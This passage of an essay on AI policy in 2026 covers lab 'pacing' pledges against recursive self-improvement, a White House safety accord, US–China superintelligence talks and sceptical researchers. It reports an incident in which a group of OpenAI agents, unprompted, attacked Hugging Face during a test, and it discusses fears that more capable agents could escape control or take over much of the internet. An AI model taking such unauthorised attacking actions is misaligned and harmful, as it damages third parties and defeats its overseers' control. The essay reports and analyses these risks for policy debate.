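Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company's own statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, puts the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Hernández would probably recognise the pattern of a company helping to write a request for its own regulation, although OpenAI's help may also have brought in more signatures.

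It is uncertain how close the companies are to automating research. Clark describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. It handled the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers it produced, finding no new contribution in either. Two papers are a small sample, and the same newsletter reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science.

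Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement, which Representative Casar wants to ban, should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". He says he changed his view because AI had begun that summer to speed up the development of its successors, and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July, although nobody had told them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

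He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to check them, while training continues. Altman said he agreed. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not protect against a system that escapes control before release.

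At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord does not prohibit any method of building AI.

Amodei accepts much of the commenter's account of the danger but not the remedy. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", but he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

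As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it for research on improving the capabilities of future models. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's earlier plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changes the slower speed to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off, so the 14-day waits would add 84 days in total.

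The promise is small, but it limits a process rather than a quantity. During those two weeks the model cannot help invent a new training method, even one nobody has thought of yet. Outsiders could not verify that Anthropic was keeping the promise unless they had good access to the company. Mowshowitz reports that evaluators now working inside AI companies were promised employee-like access but have less than that, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets.

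### Washington and Beijing

The commenter's plan depends above all on the American and Chinese governments. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term includes the chatbots people already have.

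Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described the plans for the dialogue in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US and China would share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and would have a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not its definition. One specific result, according to Bessent in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use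 AI. That agreement extends a statement by President Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Xi also wanted the two countries to always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Read literally, that aim would rule out an ASI that nobody can control, no matter how it was built. But governments often endorse such aims without giving up anything to achieve them, and Xi did not specify which work would have to stop.

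Trump was less enthusiastic. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* quotes him telling other leaders before the meeting that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation". Three days earlier, his administration had tightened China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Although the two governments have agreed to talk, each still expects the other to keep building AI.

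### Researchers who reject the premise

Some researchers think there is no such danger for leaders to understand. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades and that people can control it with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They oppose restricting who can build AI, because this would concentrate the technology in a few hands and leave society dependent on controls that may fail. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks and accidents.

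Much of the disagreement is about whether a system can become capable enough to defeat its overseers before they learn to contain it. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption will give overseers time to learn. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against that view, because the agents did damage during a test, before any customer had adopted them. But the agents were stopped by people and few people were harmed, so the incident does not show that more capable agents would be impossible to contain.

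Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees about the process as well. He has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and has founded a company to develop systems that learn how the physical world works. If he is right, people who fear only automated research on language models are focusing on the wrong research.

### Naming the process

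Many of those involved agree that advanced AI could be dangerous, but they would restrict different things, and only some of their proposals would cover a development method they do not name.

| Who | Process they treat as dangerous | What they want | Would it cover an unlisted method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | Automated AI research | Tools to slow it | Only if AI systems did the research |
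| Amodei, November 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement | Speed limits and embedded evaluators | Mainly if AI systems did the research |
| White House accord | None in particular | Company controls and outside auditors | Only if an auditor objected and the company listened |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Military action without human involvement | Human involvement and a warning channel | No |
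| The September 2025 commenter | Building any ASI that nobody understands | A ban backed by military force | Yes |

Suppose three researchers discover by themselves how to train a far more capable model on a few hundred chips. Most of the agreements in the table would give them and their colleagues no indication that they had done anything wrong. Automated research may well be the likeliest route to ASI, which is a good reason to restrict it first, but a norm that names only this route misses the others, just as a list misses any method not on it. The mirror-life researchers avoided this problem by objecting to the organism itself, regardless of who makes it or how.

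The commenter thought it might take a "first terrifying near-miss" to convince leaders. The Hugging Face incident was frightening enough to help change Amodei's mind, and two months later the American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither government has forbidden its own companies to build ASI. A worse accident might persuade them to do so, but people would still have to be able to stop it, and it might convince the governments only that the particular method involved was dangerous.
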